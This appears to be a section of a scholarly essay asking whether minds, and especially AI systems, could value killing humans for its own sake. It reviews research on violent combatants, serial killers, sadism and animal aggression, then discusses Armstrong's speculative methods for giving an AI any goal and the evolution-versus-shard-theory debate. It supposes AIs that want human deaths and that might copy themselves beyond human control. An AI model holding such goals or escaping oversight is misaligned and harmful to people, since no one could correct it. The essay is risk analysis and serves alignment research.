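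Heylighen's argument therefore works best against a machine that tries to calculate the value of every possible plan. It also gives some reason to think a system trained on human writing would usually reject a massacre, which bears on the likelihood claim. But he doesn't think such a system cares about people. He thinks it has no goals of its own and takes them from its users, some of whom may be criminals or terrorists, so he still wants safeguards against harmful requests. Human writing also includes calls for genocide, and a system that learns to continue any kind of text could learn to continue those.

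## Do any humans or animals value killing for its own sake?

Some people have killed repeatedly and said they enjoyed it, so human history is a natural place to look for a mind that values killing for its own sake. But people usually get something else out of killing, and as we saw with the test for a terminal weight, a hidden benefit can make an ordinary motive look like a hostile one. So we need to ask whether each killer would still want the death if it brought no thrill, status, revenge or power, and if nobody had ordered it.

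### Combatants who enjoy violence

Psychologists at the University of Konstanz have interviewed large numbers of people who fought in wars, many of whom described violence as exciting. The psychologists use the term "appetitive aggression" for violence that the perpetrator finds rewarding in itself. Reactive aggression comes from fear or anger at a threat, and the person feels relief once the threat has gone.

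*The Appetitive Aggression Scale* (Weierstall and Elbert, 2011) describes an interview for measuring appetitive aggression. It has 15 questions, such as whether it is fun to prepare for a fight and whether it is exciting to make an opponent really suffer. Each answer scores from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree), so totals range from 0 to 60. The sample was 1,632 people in nine groups, including perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, former child soldiers from Uganda, former fighters from Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, genocide survivors, and displaced people.

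The average answer to every question was below 1.5, and the 15 averages add up to about 14 out of 60. The highest averages were for questions about feeling a hunger or thirst to fight (1.48) and feeling powerful when going into a fight (1.46). The question closest to our test, whether the person had harmed others just because they wanted to, without a reason or an order, averaged 0.54. Only a question about sexual arousal scored lower. The scale therefore mostly measures a liking for fighting, and none of its questions is about whether the person would still want an opponent dead if the fight were dull.

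Scores vary widely between groups. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders* (Weierstall, Huth and colleagues, 2012) reports an average of 6.0 among 51 German veterans of the Second World War. *Perpetuating the cycle of violence in South African low-income communities* reports an average of 15.4 for its sample of young men. *Analyzing the microfoundations of human violence in the DRC* (Haer, Banholzer and colleagues, 2013), based on interviews with 95 former combatants in the Congo, reports averages of 27.1 for volunteers and 25.2 for those whom armed groups had abducted.

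In Scientific American's *Psychology of War Helps to Explain Atrocities*, the Konstanz team reports on interviews with 269 Rwandan prisoners accused or convicted of crimes in the 1994 genocide. More than half of the men agreed that defeating an opponent was more fun when they saw blood, as did 40% of the women. About a third of the men said that once they had got used to being cruel, they wanted to be crueller. The prisoners were describing events from many years before, and some may have hidden their enjoyment out of shame.

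The team has defined appetitive aggression in two ways. Weierstall and Elbert describe it as violence "for the purpose of experiencing violence-related enjoyment", which makes the harm a means to a feeling. Hecker, Hermenau and colleagues, in *Appetitive aggression in former combatants*, instead define it as violence whose ultimate goal is to harm others. They contrast a looter, who hurts villagers to get their property, with an attacker who mainly wants to hurt someone. Appetitive aggression would be a hostile terminal goal only under the second definition, but both papers rely on the same 15 questions, and we cannot tell from the answers which definition fits a particular fighter.

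Other rewards seem to affect how much fighters enjoy violence. In the Congo, Haer and colleagues asked people how close they still felt to their former comrades, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each step up went with 2.3 more points of appetitive aggression, and people who had received money for fighting scored 4.3 points higher than those who had not. For abducted fighters the money mattered more, and for volunteers the closeness to comrades did. Some of these fighters might enjoy violence less without the pay and the company, but enjoying the fighting may also have brought people closer to their comrades.

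Some fighters gave up safety to go back to violence. According to the Scientific American article, the researchers returned after six months to a camp in the Congolese city of Goma and found that many high scorers had rejoined armed groups, even though the members of those groups were poor, hungry and often sick. This suggests that something strongly attracted them, though not necessarily killing. One man who had stayed in the camp said he had sometimes killed "just for the fun of it" and that he missed the power.

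### Enjoyment and trauma

The more traumatic events people have lived through, the more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) they usually have, such as nightmares and constant alertness. The Konstanz team wondered whether people who enjoyed violence would suffer less. Among the German veterans, those with higher appetitive aggression scores had milder symptoms than others who had been through as many traumatic events (a standardised coefficient of −0.31, where 0 would mean no relationship). The team found the same pattern in Rwanda and Uganda. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, a replication with former combatants in Burundi, links violent offending to a taste for violence and not to post-traumatic stress.

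The results were different for Congolese fighters. Hecker and colleagues compared the highest-scoring quarter of 200 male former combatants with the lowest-scoring quarter. The high scorers had committed more kinds of violence and were more likely to have volunteered and to have joined as children. They also had slightly more PTSD symptoms on average (11.7 against 7.9, on a scale up to 51), but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the other differences.

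If the link is real, it is some evidence that these people enjoyed the violence and were not just boasting. But it may not mean that enjoyment protects people, because a man left untroubled by the war may find it easier to remember it as exciting sixty years later.

In *Lust for violence*, Elbert, Moran and Schauer draw the boldest conclusion from this research, that almost all men and some women have a latent passion for fighting and dominance, which can lead to "killing for its own sake". The evidence for "almost all men" is thin. Weierstall and Elbert acknowledge that everyone in their sample had fought in or lived through severe organised violence, and even so most scored low.

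Elbert and colleagues compare human hunters to a cat chasing a ball of wool. They say the cat wants the chase and doesn't really care about the wool. If the comparison is right, it counts against the idea that fighters value death, because the cat enjoys chasing something that was never alive just as much.

### Do most soldiers resist killing?

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall wrote that only 15 to 25% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in action. He thought ordinary people have a deep resistance to killing, even when their own lives are in danger. This seems to conflict with the idea that most men could learn to love killing.

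Marshall said his figures came from interviewing companies of soldiers soon after they had fought. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of such statistics. An officer who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. The historian Robert Engen studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the war and found no sign of the widespread failure to fire that Marshall described.

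Even accurate figures would be weak evidence of soldiers' motives. A soldier may hold his fire because he cannot see anyone to shoot at or does not want to reveal his position, and one who does fire may only want to stay alive.

There is better evidence that killing is distressing at first. The Konstanz researchers write in Scientific American that almost everyone experiences extreme stress at their first kill, except some child soldiers whom armed groups forcibly recruited before puberty. Elbert and colleagues report that fighters find killing horrendous at first but increasingly enjoyable with repetition. So Marshall may have been right that most people are reluctant to kill, even if his numbers were unreliable, and the Konstanz team may be right that many of them can come to like it.

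This taste may also fade. The Rwandan prisoners who had spent longer in ordinary society before their arrest scored lower for appetitive aggression and had more symptoms of trauma. The researchers suggest that fighters enter a "perpetrator mode" that wears off in civilian life. The prisoners might also have learned which answers other people found acceptable.

### Ordinary men and genocide

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, examines how reluctant killers keep killing. It studies Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose roughly 500 members were mostly middle-aged Germans from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander told them to murder the Jews of Józefów, a town in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. The battalion killed around 1,500 people that day and later took part in the murder of tens of thousands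 more.

Browning estimated that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot found a way to avoid it. He divided the battalion into a small group who refused or evaded the killing, a larger group who killed when told to but did not seek opportunities, and a core who became increasingly enthusiastic. In his view, most of them killed because they deferred to authority and did not want to look weak or leave the dirty work to their comrades. Without the orders and the group pressure, most of these men would have had no reason to kill anyone.

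Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) studies the same battalion and argues that the men killed willingly because they hated Jews and believed that Jews deserved to die. This would bring them closer to valuing the deaths, since they would have wanted Jews dead even without an order. But many antisemites also believed that Jews were a deadly threat to Germany. Someone who killed for that reason wanted the deaths as a means to safety, and would have lost interest in killing if he had given up the belief. He would have had a terminal goal of killing members of one group if he had gone on wanting Jews dead even though he knew that they were harmless and innocent.

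We can't easily tell how many such men there were. Most of the evidence comes from interrogations in the 1960s, when admitting to hatred or pleasure could have helped convict a man of murder under German law. The testimony therefore probably makes the killers look more reluctant than they were.

During the Second World War, the Allies secretly recorded German prisoners talking among themselves. Elbert and colleagues quote one who said that throwing bombs had become "an urge" and was "a fine feeling". He may have spoken more freely than he would have to an interrogator, but he may also have been trying to impress the other prisoners.

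### What serial killers want

Serial killers usually act alone and in secret, so obedience and group pressure explain little of their killing. Many of them still have ordinary motives. Someone who poisons relatives for their life insurance, for example, is killing for money, not for the sake of killing. The FBI's 2008 report *Serial Murder* lists anger, financial gain, ideology, power, thrill, psychosis and sex as motives, and notes that one killer can have several, which may change over time.

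In the 1980s the criminologists Ronald Holmes and James De Burger proposed an influential classification that divided serial killers into those who obey voices or visions, those with a mission to rid the world of some kind of person, those who seek pleasure, and those who seek power over their victims. Canter and Wentink tested a later version in 2004, using the records of 100 American serial killers, and found little support for separate types. Most of the killers showed signs of a wish for power and control, so those signs could not distinguish a separate type.

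A killer who wants control may have little interest in death. Jeffrey Dahmer, who murdered 17 young men and boys in the United States, told an interviewer that killing was a means to an end and the least satisfying part. He said he had wanted to keep his victims with him and control them completely. If this was true, he would have preferred them alive and under his control. A convicted murderer's account may be self-serving, but this one fits the more general finding about control.

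Mission killers seem better candidates for valuing killing for its own sake, because they want certain people gone and might be pleased if someone else killed those people. However, they often believe they are cleaning up a neighbourhood or carrying out a divine command. In those cases killing is a means to another goal, as it was for the fanatic who killed to obey his god.

The American murderer Carl Panzram, executed in 1930, expressed a wider hatred. In his prison writings he claimed 21 murders, said he was not sorry and declared that he hated the whole human race. He also described being tortured in a reform school and in prisons, and presented his crimes as repayment. He may therefore have wanted people dead because he thought humanity owed him something, even though his declaration sounds like a wish for human deaths in general, with no other purpose.

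### Students who work to cause harm

Researchers cannot offer people a chance to commit murder, so some offer them a chance to kill bugs instead. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) studied the enjoyment of cruelty in ordinary people. They asked 71 psychology students to choose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring pain from ice water. Students who chose to kill got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

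About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs, and another 27% chose to help kill them. Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing. Each standard deviation increase in score roughly doubled the odds, after allowing for gender, fear of bugs and other unpleasant personality traits. The result is imprecise because the sample was small, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers left out gender and fear of bugs. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose something else.

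Buckels and colleagues left out any pleasant or neutral task because they expected most people to choose it. Some students may therefore have chosen to kill bugs just to avoid cleaning toilets. A better test of whether people value killing for its own sake would offer a choice between killing the bugs and an equally easy job that harmed nothing.

Their other experiment came closer to this, because some of the students had to do extra work to cause harm. Another 71 students played a game of speed against an opponent who did not exist. Whenever they won, they could blast the opponent with unpleasant noise. The opponent always chose not to use noise, so the students had nothing to retaliate against. For each blast, 39 of the students also had to do the tedious work of counting how often a letter appeared in paragraphs of nonsense.

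When blasting took no work, students with high scores for either sadism or psychopathy used stronger blasts. When they had to do a task to blast, only sadism was clearly related to how often they did it (a correlation of 0.40). In the analysis that allowed for the other traits, this relationship fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08). Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists were willing to work to hurt an innocent person, which is stronger than their result justifies. Still, the study is some evidence that a few people will work to hurt a stranger.

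Later research uses related measures but does not repeat these experiments exactly. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025) reports people's reactions to short stories about harm. Everyday sadism was weakly related to feeling good about the harm (correlations of 0.13 and 0.22 for two kinds of story) and more strongly related to being willing to inflict it (0.37 and 0.44). If sadists only wanted pleasure, we might expect sadism to be more strongly related to feeling good about the harm than to being willing to inflict it. But people may be bad at reporting their pleasure, and they can say they are willing to harm someone without having to do it.

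Killing bugs is also very different from killing people. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. Many people who would happily kill an insect would presumably be horrified by the idea of killing a person.

### Mice that work for a fight

Male mice will also work for a chance to attack. In 2016 the neuroscientist Sam Golden and colleagues repeatedly put male mice with a smaller male in one compartment of a box. Aggressive mice later preferred that compartment, while non-aggressive mice avoided it. The following year, Golden's team trained male mice to press a lever for a chance to attack a younger male. About 19% of the mice in one large group behaved rather like addicts. They attacked intensely, pressed more often when each fight required more presses, and were less likely to give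 up fighting for another reward or to stop when the researchers punished them.

More recent experiments work similarly. In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* (2026), mice had 12 two-minute trials a day in which a press brought an intruder into the chamber. In *A critical role for cortical amygdala circuitry in shaping social encounters* (2023), mice had eight trials a day for 16 days.

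A mouse that presses the lever might want company rather than a fight. *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* (2024) describes a test in which some males could press for access to another male of the same strain and others for access to an empty chamber. If males press more for a companion they don't attack than for an empty chamber, some of the presses in the fighting experiments may also be for company.

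In 2016 Annegret Falkner and colleagues studied brain activity in male mice that could start trials in which they briefly met a weaker male. Cells in a small region of the hypothalamus became active while the mice were seeking the encounter, before any attack. Switching the region off made the mice seek fights less, and stimulating it made them seek fights sooner and attack harder.

The same region is involved in the attack itself. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that silencing this region stops males from attacking each other, while artificially activating it makes them attack females and even inanimate objects. An animal that attacks an inanimate object is probably not trying to kill it.

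These experiments show that attacking can be rewarding in itself, since pressing the lever brings no food, mate or territory. But the reward is a fight that the intruder normally survives. In the 2026 experiment, the researchers stopped the preliminary fights at any sign of a wound. The experiments don't suggest that a mouse wants its opponent dead, or has any concept of death.

### Predators that kill more than they eat

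Some other animals kill far more than they need. According to *Killing behaviors in rodents* (2026), grasshopper mice, which are carnivorous, killed all 25 crickets that researchers gave them at once. When they received 40 crickets one after another, they killed every one but ate only the first six or seven. *Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins Spheniscus magellanicus by Puma Puma concolor* (2026) describes at least 961 dead penguins in an Argentine national park during one breeding season. The penguins had bites to the neck, but the predator had eaten little or nothing. Tracks, droppings and sightings suggested that pumas had killed them.

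Animals sometimes kill more prey than they immediately eat, which biologists call surplus killing, and some of it has a practical explanation. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* describes a male fox that caught a large number of carp and did not immediately eat them. He did not stop a female from taking some, so he was probably storing food for his family. *Corkscrew Seals* says that in most cases of surplus killing the animal either meant to eat the prey later or was practicing hunting. The case it describes is harder to explain, because a male grey seal killed pups, ate little of each and did not store the rest.

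A predator may also have an urge to kill that does not depend on hunger. Prey usually escapes, so an animal that attacks whenever it can will rarely end up with too much food. Penguins crowded together on a small island give a puma far more chances to attack than usual. It could then keep killing because each penguin triggers another attack, without wanting there to be fewer penguins.

Surplus killing occurs even in *Cordylophora caspia*, a small relative of jellyfish that has no brain. *Effect of salinity on the feeding behavior of Cordylophora caspia* reports that it killed more than 80% of the tiny crustaceans around it, many more than it could eat during the experiment. So we can't tell whether a predator wanted the deaths just from how many animals it killed.

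### Do they want the killing or the pleasure?

Most of the people and animals that seem to kill for fun would presumably stop if killing no longer thrilled them. This doesn't show that they valued only the pleasure and not the killing. Someone who sings alone in the kitchen would probably stop if singing gave her no pleasure, but we would normally say that she likes singing, not that she uses it as a means to something else.

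In this everyday sense, some humans seem to value killing for its own sake. The man in Goma who killed for fun was not trying to get money or protect himself, and many of his comrades did the same. The evidence is mostly what people say about themselves, but it comes from several countries and fits the fact that some of them gave up a great deal to return to the fighting.

A hostile terminal goal also requires the killer to care about what happens to his victims, not only about how killing makes him feel. A man who kills for the thrill might be satisfied with a perfect illusion. In the bug experiment, the grinder killed nothing, but the students believed it did, and some of them enjoyed using it. It would be interesting to know how many would still have chosen the machine if they had known about the barrier. Those who lost interest would have wanted the bugs to die, not just to hear the crunching,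 though perhaps only because they enjoyed killing them.

A sadist who cares about the victim's suffering itself, and would refuse an actor pretending to be in pain, wants to harm people. But he may not want them dead, because dead people cannot suffer.

Revenge is different because it is often about what happens to the victim. A woman who wants her brother's murderer dead would not accept a drug that merely made her believe he had died, but she might be content if someone else killed him or he died in an accident. In this respect she cares more about the death than the thrill killer does. But she would stop wanting it if she learned he was innocent, so she seems to want it as justice or repayment.

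The closest case to a terminal goal of killing humans would be hatred that no longer depends on a grievance. Ill-treatment may cause someone to hate people without being his reason for wanting them dead. Panzram valued human deaths for their own sake if he would still have wanted strangers dead after accepting that they owed him nothing and that he would never enjoy or hear of their deaths. His writings are our only evidence, and they don't settle whether he would have.

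## What can human minds tell us about other possible minds?

If a historian proved that Carl Panzram wanted strangers dead for no further purpose, that one case would show that a mind can value killing humans for its own sake. If every known killer turned out to have some further purpose, we would learn that the goal is rare or absent among people, but much less about whether other kinds of mind could have it.

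### What a search can show

If researchers tested 3,000 randomly chosen people and found nobody who values human deaths as an end, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the population has that goal. If a proportion p of the population has it, the chance that one random person lacks it is 1 − p, and the chance that all 3,000 lack it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.1% and smaller when p is higher, so if the goal were more common, the researchers would very probably have found someone who had it. A shortcut for calculating this limit, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of people tested.

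A rate of 0.1% would still mean eight million people in a world of eight billion. To bring the upper limit down to one person in a million, the researchers would have to test three million people and find no cases. They would also need a test that never misses, and people who want others dead have a reason to lie. If the test detected only one in ten of the people who had the goal, 3,000 negative results would put the upper limit at 1%.

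The limit applies only to the population the researchers sampled. Three thousand people drawn at random from Peru would tell us about Peruvians, and perhaps about humans in general if we have reason to think Peruvians are typical. The calculation gives no limit for minds that came about in another way, such as those of aliens or machines.

### Eight billion people and one kind of brain

The billions of people who have ever lived are a poor sample of minds in general because they have a common ancestry and very similar brains. We learn less about minds from each extra person than we would from a mind with a separate origin, just as we learn less about bread from another slice of the same loaf than from a slice of a different one.

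We can put a number on this. Suppose that we score n minds on some trait, and that any two of them have a correlation of r. If one mind's score has a variance of σ², the average of all n scores has a variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of N independent minds would have a variance of σ² / N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample, the number of independent minds that would be just as informative:

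N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Effective sample from 10 minds | From 1,000 minds | From 8 billion minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If r is the correlation between human minds, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, however many minds we add. With r at 0.9, all of humanity counts as about 1.1 independent minds. Observing one independent mind that doesn't value killing humans for its own sake tells us very little about how common that goal is, because even if 95% of minds had it, there would be a 5% chance of picking one that didn't.

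These values of r are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real value. To measure it, we would have to compare humans with minds from many other origins, such as evolution on other planets or different ways of training machines. The correlation is high if minds with the same origin resemble each other much more than they resemble minds with other origins. It also depends on the trait, since nearly all humans feel hunger but their tastes in music vary widely.

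Bostrom describes humanity as a tight cluster in the space of possible minds, which amounts to claiming that r is high. His evidence is that human brains have nearly the same anatomy, though he concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can profoundly affect how a brain works. *Mammalian Value Systems* gives another reason to expect human goals to be similar. It divides human values into three parts: values we share with other mammals, the effects of human cognition, and thousands of years of cultural history. Attachment, anger, playfulness and territoriality belong to the mammalian part. Cultural histories can differ enormously while people still have the same basic emotions.

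If we met intelligent aliens, we could study minds that originated separately from ours. Bostrom thinks it would not be very surprising if they too had motives related to food, injury and offspring, because they would also have evolved. An artificial mind need not have any of these motives, so studying a few alien species could teach us a good deal about evolved minds but little about machines.

Engineers could also make evidence from humans more relevant by building AIs that resemble us. *Mammalian Value Systems* calls this anthropomorphic design and suggests that safety may even require it. The paper contrasts this with anthropomorphic bias, the assumption that any AI will be like a human, and says that in practice people who assume this almost always expect the AI to be malevolent. Because human minds are a small effective sample, they are as weak a basis for expecting malevolent machines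 as for expecting decent ones.

The researcher Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* counts each of the billions of humans as a separate data point, because their brains, rewards and surroundings all differ somewhat. This variety helps with Pope's question, which is how the experiences a learner finds rewarding shape what it comes to value. For example, we can compare many lives to find out which childhoods tend to produce violent adults. But all those children learned with human brains, and Pope says that humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, which "greatly limits" what we can conclude about AI from them.

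### Copying a goal into a machine

A human example of a goal would prove more if we could give that goal to another kind of mind. Armstrong argues that if we can build AIs at all, we could build one with any goal, however bizarre, "as long as there is a single human who ever had it". Human motives vary widely, and his examples include saints, serial killers, firefighters, people who eat parts of themselves and the crowds who once enjoyed public executions. He adds that biographies of famous people understate this variety because they cover only people whose societies let them rise.

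His inference is strongest for a whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of a particular person's brain. If the person wanted human deaths for their own sake, an accurate copy would want them too. Nobody has made such a copy of a human brain, and Bostrom warns that uploading someone, or later enhancing the copy, could easily corrupt the person's goals. A fighter's taste for violence may also depend on a racing heart and a rush of adrenaline, in which case engineers would have to simulate his body as well. These are reasons to expect that some copies would fail to preserve the goal, but they don't show that every copy would fail, and one success would put the goal in a machine.

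The inference is weaker for machines that are not copies. Armstrong observes that evolution has produced human-like agents once, so a similar process could do so again. He also expects designers to imitate the human mind, because it is our only real model of general intelligence, and to find human goals the easiest to implement, because we understand them best. But people can understand a goal such as kindness without knowing how to instil it in a machine.

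This argument also requires a human who valued killing humans for its own sake, and no killer so far clearly qualifies. Armstrong therefore describes several ways to go beyond the human range. One is to start with a human-like AI whose goals can change, then repeatedly reward it for more extreme behavior. He suggests making a saint more and more saintly, but the same method might turn someone who enjoys hurting people into someone who wants them dead. If the AIs ran fast enough, we could also raise societies of them under different evolutionary pressures and see which goals emerged.

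Another way is to edit the goal directly. Armstrong imagines a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poor countries but has no wish to meet the people she saves. He then imagines copying her mind and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". If that works, we could presumably replace it with "ending lives". He calls this method more speculative. It could fail if her wish to save lives depends on compassion, fear of death and many memories. Changing one idea might then leave the copy confused or horrified by its own plans rather than devoted to the new goal.

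He also suggests flipping random bits in an AI's program. This would probably make the AI less intelligent, but evolution or some other process could then improve it, and part of the change to its goals might survive. Finally, two AIs could negotiate a joint goal and merge. If one had the goal of causing deaths and the other of making paperclips, the merged AI might be close to the "paperclips + w × deaths" agent from the numerical test.

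Armstrong concludes that such methods could almost certainly give a human-level AI any goal that humans can comprehend. His examples don't justify that much confidence, because nobody had tried the methods on a human-level AI. But only one of the methods has to work, so someone who thinks that no machine could value human deaths has to explain why all of them would fail.

Armstrong's example of computer games shows how a transfer could go wrong. Many players of *The Sims* enjoy tormenting their characters, and he suggests that an AI could have the same goal in reality if we removed its distinction between reality and fiction. Yet a player who traps a character in a swimming pool may enjoy it only because nobody gets hurt. If so, the player's goal depends on the distinction that the AI would lack.

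### What natural selection would remove

If few or no people want human deaths for their own sake, natural selection may be the reason. A man who wants everyone dead has little reason to spare his children or allies, and his neighbours have a strong motive to kill him. If children tend to inherit this desire, it should become rarer over time.

Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, hypothesises that early humans learned to plot together against antisocial members of their group and kill them at little risk to themselves. Repeated over many generations, these executions would have favoured people who got on with their group. He dates the first signs of this "self-domestication" to about 300,000 years ago, which leaves time for at least 12,000 generations.

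Even a tiny reproductive disadvantage can make an inherited trait very rare over thousands of generations. Suppose an inherited wish for human deaths reduced the number of a person's descendants by 0.1% in each generation. In a simple model, the share of people with the wish would also fall by 0.1% each generation, and after 12,000 generations it would be about 1/160,000 of what it was. The model leaves out new mutations, which could keep bringing the wish back, and it doesn't apply to a wish that people acquire from experience.

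We should therefore expect the goal to be rare in humans whether or not it is possible for minds in general. Suppose we give equal odds to two hypotheses. The first is that no mind can value human deaths for their own sake, so we are certain to find no case. The second is that such minds are possible but selection has nearly eliminated them among humans, which gives us, say, a 90% chance of finding no confirmed case. Finding none should raise our estimate for the first hypothesis only from 50% to about 53%.

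Natural selection hasn't stopped mammals from killing members of their own species. In 2016 the ecologist José María Gómez and colleagues published a study of how often this happens. They compiled data on more than 4 million deaths, covering 1,024 mammal species and about 600 human populations from the last 50,000 years, according to the University of Granada's *violence in humans has some deep evolutionary roots*. Killing by the same species accounted for 0.3% of deaths across all the mammals and about 2% among early humans, according to The New Daily's *Human tendency to kill is because we're primates* (2016). Meerkats had the highest rate, at more than 19% of deaths, according to Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016).

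These figures count deaths and don't measure motives. An animal that kills a rival's young may leave more food for its own, so selection can favour some killing within a species even if it disfavours a general desire for others to die. Wrangham's executioners are an example, because the process that removed violent individuals may also have favoured people who could calmly plan a killing as a means to another end.

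The rate at which humans kill each other is not fixed either. Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence* explains that 2% is the rate we would expect from our place among the primates, and that the observed rate has varied over time and between political systems. Gómez says in the article that our evolutionary history is "not a total straitjacket". If laws and customs can change how often people kill, a low murder rate doesn't show that few people want anyone dead, since some may hold back only because they fear prison.

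Related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so the 1,024 species are not independent data points. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared several kinds of aggression in 100 primate species, including humans. Shared ancestry had a stronger effect on lethal aggression than on mild aggression, and the two seem to have evolved largely separately. A species that squabbles constantly may therefore rarely kill. This makes it risky to treat a taste for fighting, which is mainly what the Konstanz interviews measured, as a weaker form of a wish to kill.

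The selection argument doesn't automatically apply to machines. It works for humans because someone who wants humans dead threatens his own relatives and companions. An AI with the same wish would not threaten other AIs, so it could cooperate with them and copy itself. Humans might refuse to copy it, but only if they discovered what it wanted and were still in control.

### Are intelligent people kinder?

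Armstrong uses scientists to argue that intelligence doesn't make people kinder. If it did, we might hope that a superintelligence would be very kind. Charles Darwin was humanitarian, Isaac Newton was vindictive, and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun was amoral. Armstrong thinks few scientists have been in a position to show genuine evil, but he names four who did. The mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard were committed Nazis, the mathematician Ted Kaczynski sent bombs through the post, and Shirō Ishii directed lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army.

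The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sees the opposite pattern in the same period. According to Dung's account of his argument, very few great scientists and other intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. Most leading researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism.

Both arguments rely on well-known people chosen after the fact. Armstrong's list is good evidence that high intelligence doesn't exclude cruelty, because one clear example is enough, but it can't show that the two are unrelated. Aaronson's claim is about frequency, so it does bear on whether they are related, but intelligence is only one possible explanation for the pattern he describes. Many of the scientists who left, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish. They had lost their posts or were in danger, so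 they had strong reasons to oppose Hitler whatever their moral insight. Eminent scientists could also find work abroad more easily than factory workers could.

Measurements across whole populations would be better evidence than either list, but they too would be hard to interpret. If people with higher test scores committed fewer violent crimes, they might be kinder, but they might also be richer, better at avoiding arrest, or able to get what they wanted without violence. A moderate relationship would also leave many exceptions. Suppose that intelligence and a disposition to violence both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of −0.2 between them. Someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence would then have about a 0.3% chance of being among the most violent 1% of people. That is well below the average chance of 1%, but a large country would still have thousands of people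 who were both very intelligent and very violent.

The relationship between intelligence and moral thinking might also depend on caring about other people, which other minds might not do. The scientists who condemned Nazism presumably cared already, and their intelligence may have helped them work out what that required. Railton's idea that moral and general learning develop together in children may therefore not extend to machines. Dung accepts that intelligence and moral thinking seem to go together, but he thinks a superintelligence with other goals would usually keep them, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

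### Did evolution get what it selected for?

Studying humans may also help us understand how minds acquire goals. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that it passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. But few people care about that number. They want food, sex, friendship and music, and many use contraception to have sex without passing on their genes. Yudkowsky, whom Pope quotes, concludes that optimising hard for one thing doesn't produce a mind that wants that thing, and says this is what happened "in the only case we know about".

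If he is right, a process for making minds can produce terminal goals that it did not select for. One case is enough to show that this is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it happens, and it doesn't suggest that the unintended goals will be hostile. Those that humans ended up with include a love of dogs as well as a taste for revenge.

Pope rejects the comparison. He argues that evolution shaped our values only indirectly, by shaping how the brain learns and the circuits that make some experiences rewarding, and that each person then learned their values from their own life. He and the researcher Alex Turner have developed this into "shard theory", in which reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, so that a person gradually comes to value the things they were thinking about. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they never thought about it while being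 rewarded and could not learn to value it. Selection therefore had no variation in how much people valued fitness to act on. On this account, humans were bound not to care about fitness, and this tells us little about goals that a learner can easily think about.

Pope thinks individual lives are a better guide, and finds the results more regular. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a world without them, and he doubts that giving this person enormous power would make them wipe dogs out. Most people also wouldn't press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed a beloved relative. He roughly estimates that human learning should supply 60% of our evidence about how training shapes goals and evolution 4%, with the rest coming from fields such as economics and machine learning. He later said he had shifted a lot of weight towards machine learning.

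Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares ancient and modern humans to separate training runs of the same system, because people born today learn from ice cream and contraceptives as they grow up. A hunter-gatherer who suddenly arrived in a supermarket, by contrast, would be a mind trained in one environment and placed in another. So if modern people have different values from their ancestors, this doesn't show that a trained mind's values break down when its surroundings change.

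Pope has a good case that the comparison with evolution is loose. However, his preferred evidence is limited in the way any human sample is, because it comes only from people whose brains have human reward circuits. A child who enjoys a dog's company already has a brain that finds affection rewarding. Pope's example of the dog lover is also an untested prediction about what an ordinary person would do with extraordinary power.

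The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution succeeded with humans by its own standard, because intelligence enormously increased their numbers. It also argues that if intelligent species often ended up with goals that stopped them reproducing, we would expect to find traces of their failures, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, though, because perhaps no other species was ever intelligent enough to build cities. And a growing population shows that most people don't destroy their own kind, but a few could still want to.

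None of these readings rules out a hostile terminal goal, and Pope's explanation for why we don't value genetic fitness removes one possible obstacle. He says people usually come to value things that are easy to form a concept of, and even children can form a concept of human death. On his account, whether a mind came to value human deaths would depend mainly on what it had found rewarding. That fits the fighters who found killing horrible at first and came to enjoy it with repetition. It also suggests that a learner without the human reluctance to kill might need fewer repetitions.

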